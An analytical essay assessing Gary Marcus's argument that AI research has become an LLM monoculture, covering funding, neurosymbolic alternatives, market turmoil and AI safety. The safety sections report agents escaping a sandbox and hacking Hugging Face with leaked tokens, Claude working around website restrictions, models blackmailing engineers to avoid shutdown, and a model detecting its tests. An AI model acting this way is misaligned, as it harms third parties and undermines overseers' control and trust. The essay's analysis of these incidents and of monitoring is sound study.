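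These figures suggest that not everyone in the field works on LLMs, though they probably understate the concentration. A paper on robots or images may rely on an LLM without listing the term as a keyword. Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending, since one large training run can cost more than thousands of academic projects. Much of the remaining work also uses neural networks. Diffusion models, which generate images, accounted for another 2,101 topic labels in 2025. The evidence therefore supports Karen Hao's broad complaint about neural networks more than a narrow one about LLMs.

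*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers from before and after 2022. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but computer science papers became more alike as the field focused on deep learning and generative AI. The paper treats this as part of an established pattern of computer scientists converging on whatever is new.

Many researchers were working in this environment without believing that it would lead to general intelligence. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, 67 percent of them mainly academics and 19 percent from corporate research. As Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve general intelligence. The question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs. A little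 over half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8 percent of those estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50 percent symbolic techniques.

That is more support than Marcus usually gets credit for. But the respondents chose to take part, most were outside the companies building the largest models, and they answered before the mathematical results of 2026. The survey is good evidence that the concentration of money did not come from a scientific consensus, but it doesn't show whether the respondents would have done different work with different funding.

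### How a good idea can lose

Research can narrow without anybody intending it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were bad at doing the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many of them at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

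Symbolic AI had benefited from the same kind of luck earlier. The programming languages LISP and Prolog were well suited to logic, and AI students were expected to know at least one of them. People who wanted to build neural networks had to work with awkward tools, and several of the specialized machines of the 1980s also favoured logic programs. This history gives reason to doubt that the most popular method must be the best, including when that method was symbolic AI.

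Today chip designers optimize for the neural networks that companies already sell. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million, so designers had good reason to avoid speculative ideas. She describes capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the chips that make ordinary neural networks fast. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that the fit between current chips and transformers, the design behind most LLMs, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, another way of generating language.

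This gives Marcus only limited support. Many symbolic programs run well on CPUs, which are cheap and widely available, so current hardware is probably a bigger obstacle to unusual neural networks than to symbolic AI. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Klinger and his colleagues describe another possible mechanism, from a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the model, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and preserving a second-best alternative. The alternative is valuable to everyone if the dominant technology later fails, but the people who kept it alive capture only part of that value. Each researcher therefore has a strong incentive to join the majority, even when society would benefit from more variety. The model does not estimate how much too narrow AI has become.

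### Whether alternatives have lost out

Some people who do not share Marcus's commitments have also questioned the concentration on LLMs. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped bring about the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, as saying that "we need to go back to the age of research". Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that scaling had left the industry with more companies than ideas. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years, because it had encouraged laboratories to stop publishing and drawn nearly everybody into LLMs. Yann LeCun advised students that same year not to work on LLMs, since large companies were already handling that work.

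They agree much less about what should come next. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, and has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. Chollet is closer to Marcus and wants neural networks to guide a search for programs. But he also described OpenAI's o3 as "deep learning-guided program search", in remarks that the programmer Willison quotes. If he is right, one of the supposedly neglected ideas is already part of a leading LLM. Each of the three has founded a company to pursue his own approach, so each has something to gain from the view that LLMs receive too much money.

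Those companies are themselves evidence against the strongest version of Marcus's claim, that there is no oxygen left for anything else. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion in April 2025, and LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. (Sutskever has published little about his method, so Safe Superintelligence may turn out to be less of an alternative than it sounds.)

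Three billion dollars is a lot for two young laboratories, but it is small compared with spending on the dominant approach. Dubach puts the largest cloud companies' latest commitments to AI computing at $500 billion. If we treat that as a year's spending, the two investments together equal 0.6 percent of it.

This comparison gives only a sense of scale. The $500 billion mostly buys equipment, much of which will serve customers, whereas the $3 billion has to support research for several years. The $3 billion also covers only two companies, leaving out other start-ups, university grants, and unconventional projects inside the large companies. Most importantly, the ratio doesn't show what Sutskever and LeCun would have raised without the boom, since investors who had never seen ChatGPT might not have offered either of them a billion dollars.

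The boom may have helped alternatives in other ways. The number of papers outside language modelling nearly doubled in three years. Better tools are also available to everyone. Even AlexNot, a symbolic program that uses no neural networks, was built with Claude's help on code and research.

On the other hand, the boom made it much harder to compete with the largest laboratories. Hooker argues in a later paper, which Dubach quotes, that the growth in computing "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress." Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, likewise complain of a "monolithic perspective" and higher barriers for those outside large technology companies. They advocate neurosymbolic AI, but the barriers are real for any idea that needs a large experiment to test it.

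Even where LLMs have clearly displaced other work, the loss may be small. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of neural machine translation papers at ACL, a language technology conference, peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference grew enormously. Some translation researchers presumably moved to LLMs because LLMs translate well. I would call this substitution, which we should want when a better method comes along. Crowding out in Marcus's sense requires that the abandoned work would have been fruitful.

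### How alternatives do when people try them

Marcus's most favourable numbers come from a robotics study. In February 2026 Timothy Duggan and three colleagues released a study of robots solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. They compared vision-language-action models, which are related to LLMs and turn images and instructions into movements, with a hybrid that used neural networks for perception and a symbolic planner to choose the moves.

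Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time with three blocks, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

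The Tower of Hanoi is nearly ideal for a symbolic planner because a few exact rules determine every legal move. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose and that a general system would have to work out what it needs for each new problem. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a neural robot model's success on a set of long manipulation tasks from 17.3 to 97.6 percent. That experiment did not include the Tower of Hanoi, so it does not refute Duggan's result, but it is a reason not to treat 34 percent as the limit of the neural approach.

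The advantage of hybrids extends beyond one puzzle. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes fairly small language models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, that plan household tasks under explicit rules about which actions are possible at each moment. They substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly, and they generated less text. Here the symbolic part made a smaller LLM more useful, which is roughly the division of labour that Marcus recommends.

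In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger use AlexNot for a more extreme test of how far a program can get on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. AlexNot generates many small programs, keeps and varies those that describe the examples most compactly, and uses the best ones to answer. People can read every step of its reasoning.

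| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Test set | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public evaluation | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, the neural winner of the 2025 contest | 24.0% | private evaluation | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC combined | 31.53% | 2026 contest leaderboard | not comparable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | ARC Prize's verified test | not comparable |

The 2025 contest figures come from ARC Prize, and Astra's score comes from the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. AlexNot is more than 5,000 times cheaper per task than NVARC, and adding it to NVARC seems to have raised the score by several points. But AlexNot's 13.33 percent is not directly comparable with the 2025 contestants' scores, because the scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles. A public set is also easier to prepare for, since developers can look at it while they build their system.

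Adjusting for test sets would not close the gap with Astra, however. OpenAI's o3 had scored only 3 percent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, so LLMs went from below AlexNot's level to nearly perfect in a year and a half. The field has lost little by concentrating on LLMs if the goal is to solve the puzzles at any price. But if the goal is cheap reasoning that people can inspect, AlexNot's performance suggests that there may be a lot left to find, and its makers got this far with a tiny fraction of a large laboratory's resources. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and say that their combined result shows the value of using both approaches.

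With a billion dollars behind it, AlexNot might improve as neural networks did once they had GPUs, or it might stall like Cyc. A neural network in 1990 would also have looked unimpressive beside the best symbolic systems. A small project's score, whether low or promising, is therefore weak evidence of how much was lost by neglecting alternatives.

### If the bet does not pay

Marcus also makes a separate economic argument. In August 2023 he warned that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He argued that because companies were using very similar techniques and data, OpenAI would lose its lead, no company would have much of a technical advantage, and price wars would eat up their profits. He returned to the warning on 13 November 2026 in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), saying that falling share prices looked like "a bubble popping". Over six months, Nvidia's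 shares had fallen 29 percent, Oracle's 35 percent and those of the cloud company CoreWeave 54 percent. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

Revenue is the strongest evidence against him. Anthropic's sales reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Customers do not spend that kind of money on a dud. Yet Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and its growth was slowing. Its rise even fits one part of the 2023 forecast, since a rival with broadly similar technology managed to challenge OpenAI's lead. So Marcus was wrong about demand, at least so far, and has a better case about profits. (Price wars are of course good for everybody who uses the models.)

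The Bank of England shares some of Marcus's concern about the finances. Reuters reported in late November that the Bank saw AI borrowing as a growing risk to the financial system and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In circular financing, companies in the industry fund one another's purchases, and Marcus had made a similar point about firms that relied on Nvidia's money. This danger comes from debt and companies' dependence on each other. It could exist in an industry with many competing technologies, although a shared technology makes it more likely that bad news about one company will hurt the rest.

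The S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent in the week after Marcus's post, its worst five days in 18 months, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). By 20 November it was more than 10 percent below its record, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. It rose 4.1 percent on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive it had removed the day before Marcus's post, according to ABC 10 News' *US stocks soar and recover much of last week's brutal loss* (2026). But two days later Nvidia was trading below its price at the time of Huang's removal, Tangermann (2026) notes in *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen*.

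AI shares dropped again on 4 December. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) connects the fall to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the investment, and to a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Marcus has been raising those doubts since 2023. But investors were also reacting to the upheaval at Nvidia, an investigation of its accounting, new limits on chip exports, and elections in which candidates had won on anti-AI platforms. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that the fall came in the same weeks as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to conclude from the fall that LLMs don't work.

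A crash would not necessarily send money to the alternatives. The investors who funded AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence were betting on the same boom, and might well stop investing in AI altogether. The AI winter that Marcus feared in 2018 would be hard on small laboratories with unproven ideas, while the largest technology companies could still pay for research out of their other businesses.

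## What the argument means for AI safety

Marcus's warning about safety would apply even if the industry's finances were sound. He explains it most fully in his September essay *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He writes that LLMs are often spectacularly right but sometimes bafflingly wrong, and that nobody can predict which. Companies have still put them at the core of AI agents and given those agents internet access. Marcus writes that "it was a mistake to put all our eggs in an erratic basket." A year earlier, he argued in a talk that we have organized our whole society around "a single, experimental technology", as Zuckerman (2025) reports in *Govern or be governed*.

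Marcus wants developers either to make LLMs reliable or to start over and "make determinism the central mission." A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. He points out that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own.

Marcus seems to want a system whose rules people can state in advance and check, and determinism doesn't guarantee that. The small network he trained in 1997 was deterministic, and it was reliably wrong about 15. An LLM's randomness comes mostly from a final step that picks among likely next words. Developers can largely switch that step off, and the model will then make the same mistake every time. His comparison is also a little unfair, because nobody lets a route planner write and run its own code, and modern search and recommendation engines rely heavily on neural networks.

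The essay blames the choice of LLMs as the core technology. Blaming the research monoculture as well requires assuming that, with more funding, alternatives would by now be both useful and easier to control. That assumption is an inference from Marcus's wider view, as is the idea that reliance on similar models will make many institutions fail at once.

### The harms he fears and the rules he wants

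Marcus thinks AI is too unreliable for the power people are giving it, whereas many others who warn about AI expect it to become too clever to control. He doubts that machines could wipe out a species as widespread and resilient as ours, and says "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high." The catastrophes he has in mind are AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. In September, Jacob Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus disagreed about the timing but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading laboratories plausible, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

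Marcus gives as much attention to harms that have already occurred. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he lists deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking in October, but concedes that the effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he compared AI companies to factories that dumped chemicals in the water and left society to deal with them.

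Some of these dangers depend little on the type of AI, because a company could also fail to monitor or contain a hybrid system. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One agent had written that it was attacking a third party with leaked tokens, which work like passwords, and that this was "arguably unauthorized". In Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus says that such systems do not really understand an instruction not to steal credentials. But he puts much of the blame on OpenAI for failing to monitor the agents and for weak sandboxes, the software barriers that should have kept them off the internet.

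Marcus's demands grew quickly that autumn. In the August interview he asked for mandatory best practices that change over time, as in finance, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. On 3 September he thought a temporary pause might be necessary. Six days later he called for one on "incorrigible AI", his term for AI that we cannot trust or align with human values. Safety researchers usually use "incorrigible" more narrowly, for a system that resists correction or shutdown. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Marcus responded with *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), which compares the agents to cars with defective brakes.

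Marcus does not want a permanent ban on superhuman AI. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a bill to prohibit it, arguing that the bill is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more powerful general systems once they had shown a capable independent authority that people could control them. He also wants a federal AI agency, a deal with China, and, as in aviation, both regulation and legal liability. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he recalls telling Senator Josh Hawley in 2023 that lawsuits alone would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade.

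None of these measures requires funding neurosymbolic research, and a person could support all of them without thinking the field is a monoculture. Aguirre's test might still help the alternatives, because it would reward whichever design is easiest to check, and regulators would not have to pick one.

### Whether the monoculture has weakened safety methods

Alignment training follows a model's initial training and aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Marcus's theory predicts this kind of failure, in which a model behaves well near its training examples but has trouble further from them.

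But some alignment training carries over surprisingly well. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of removing this behaviour from older Claude models. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. As *AI safety at the frontier* notes, such training also makes the test less useful as a warning. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

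The two findings are compatible. Examples of the right action taught the model a narrow habit, while practice in ethical reasoning generalized more widely. This resembles Marcus's algebra lesson, in which knowing the rule works better than seeing a few pairs of numbers. However, the model was an ordinary LLM and learned this without a symbolic component to hold the rule.

OpenAI got weaker results from a related method. It gave a model documents depicting either misaligned or aligned AI, at a stage between initial and later training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those depicted, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that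 teaches a model the content of its specification at a similar stage, and reports that this does improve generalization. The experiments used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict one another, but a developer could hardly rely on the approach yet.

A good score can also be misleading. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but had detected that it was being tested.

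Today's safety methods are unreliable, but that does not show that the monoculture made them so. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center (no relation to the ARC-AGI puzzles), argues that the breakdown of monitoring and control techniques seems "highly correlated across different methods". The reason it gives is that at some point people with only untrusted advice to go on will not recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. This problem is not specific to LLMs, since people would have the same trouble with a sufficiently capable hybrid.

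Hybrids would also face the problem of generalization. Suppose engineers give a robot an explicit rule never to injure a person. In Marcus's designs, a neural network would still have to identify whether the shape behind a curtain is a person. If it gets this wrong, the robot can follow its rule and still hurt somebody. The engineers would at least have a better chance of finding out whether the rule or the perception had failed, which is a real advantage. Without a very capable hybrid to test, it is hard to know how much safer this would make such a system.

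### What a formal proof guarantees

Marcus's best safety argument for symbols is that people can prove things about them. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years.

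Proving something about a program requires an exact statement of the property and some assumptions about the conditions in which the program runs. The proof then shows that the property holds for every input the statement covers, whereas testing tries only some of them. In one proof, Claude showed that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they are single-threaded (they carry out one sequence of instructions at a time).

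That guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads. It also doesn't rule out a faulty chip, or a program that runs smoothly but computes the wrong thing. Proving that a program has no memory errors also doesn't keep out intruders with working credentials, such as the leaked tokens that agents used in the attack on Hugging Face.

The project is evidence in favour of both hybrid systems and LLMs. Claude did the work that had made verification so expensive, and a symbolic checker made the results trustworthy. This is close to the division of labour Marcus has long recommended. But it also counts against his complaint that LLMs take resources from other approaches, because an LLM made an old symbolic method far more practical.

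But the proofs cover the libraries, not Claude. To prove that an AI agent is safe, somebody would first have to define "does no serious harm" as precisely as we can define "never reads outside its own memory". Nobody knows how to do that, and a symbolic design would not supply the definition.

### When many people rely on similar models

Deployment monoculture can do damage even when every system works as intended. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models two firms that hire from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can use its own human evaluators, who make independent mistakes, or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. If both choose the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and both may pass over a good candidate whom the algorithm underrates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that,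 under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two together make worse hires than if both had used human evaluators.

The more obvious safety danger is that backups fail together. Suppose three models check a piece of code, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If their errors coincide exactly, all three miss it in 10 percent of cases, a hundred times as often, and the second and third models add nothing. Partial overlap also greatly increases joint failures. If the three behave as a single model in 30 percent of cases and independently in the rest, all three miss it about 3.1 percent of the time.

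Real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 LLMs using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. The 60 percent figure cannot be used directly in the arithmetic above, because it measures how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models fail.

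*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, examines what happens when one AI model grades or trains another. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the team measured the agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 90 percent of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, they will agree about 81.3 percent of the time. If they instead agree 90 percent of the time, κ is about 0.46, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The team's full measure also uses the probability that a model gives each option. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike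 as ability rose. The study also found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two had different knowledge.

The people who check LLMs' work may be converging as well. Sourati (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, warns that people who increasingly rely on the same models may come to write and reason alike. If they do, checkers could pick up some of the models' blind spots, although the review covers the diversity of human thought, not errors in oversight.

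Building AI systems by different methods might improve safety, but it does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. These were conventional programs made of explicit rules, and the programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. A hybrid system and an LLM might likewise share errors because they learned from the same flawed data, or because the hybrid uses an LLM to read its instructions.

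A hospital can reduce its exposure to shared errors today by choosing two LLMs that make different mistakes, without waiting for a new branch of AI.

### Safety reasons to keep one design

When models share a design, safety findings from one are easier to apply to others. One possible reason is that different neural networks learn similar features and internal circuits, as Chris Olah and colleagues speculated in *Zoom In* (2020). If so, understanding one network helps researchers understand the next. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios worked on models from across the industry, and OpenAI was able to test another team's training documents on its own model and found that they had little effect. If there were a dozen unrelated designs, researchers would have to redo much of this work for each.

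Many LLMs also have the unexpected advantage of reasoning in words. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at several laboratories and universities argue that people can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, although the reasoning is incomplete and developers could easily lose the ability to read it. They warn that newer designs might reason in internal numbers instead. The agent that attacked Hugging Face left the sort of written warning that Korbak and his colleagues have in mind, and OpenAI failed to act on it. Marcus complains that GPT-6 Astra "reduces monitorability", so he evidently sees some value in being able to read a model's reasoning.

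Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, fears that an alternative to LLMs would be worse. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he argues that a future design unlike LLMs could need much less computing power, reach superintelligence with little warning, and be harder to align because it would learn less by imitating people. This objection is stronger against new kinds of learning system than against a program like AlexNot, whose every step people can read. But nobody knows whether such programs would stay readable if they became as capable as LLMs.

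In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for outlawing the publication of research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, since every new route to superintelligence could bring it closer. Marcus reviewed the book and rejects its prediction of extinction, but this argument is awkward for him. If he is right that hybrids are the way to general intelligence, a CERN-sized effort to build them would probably make it arrive sooner. He would presumably answer that hybrids would be easier to control, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at scale.

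### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, also wants a different design. He and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The system would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would answer questions by weighing what each theory implies:

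P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose an AI agent proposes releasing a new chemical, and two theories fit the evidence. The first has a 90 percent probability and implies a 1 percent chance of serious harm, while the second has a 10 percent probability and implies a 50 percent chance. A system that used only the more probable theory would report a risk of 1 percent. Scientist AI would weight both theories by their probability and report 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9 percent, and could block the release if the limit were 2 percent. Bengio hopes to use it this way, as a guardrail around less trustworthy agents.

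Bengio and Marcus agree that the usual way of building AI is part of the danger, but disagree about what is wrong with it. Marcus wants determinism because he objects to unreliability, while Bengio objects to machines that pursue goals. Bengio's remedy, Scientist AI, depends on probabilities, and neural networks would do much of the estimating. He and his colleagues expect more computing power to improve the estimates. His proposal therefore shows that someone can reject the dominant approach for safety reasons without giving up neural networks or scaling.

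People could still turn an AI built only to answer questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out its answers. Customers are now paying for agents, and a cautious adviser may be harder to sell. If a guardrail learns from the same data as the agent it monitors, the two may share blind spots, so its builders would need to measure how often both miss the same danger.
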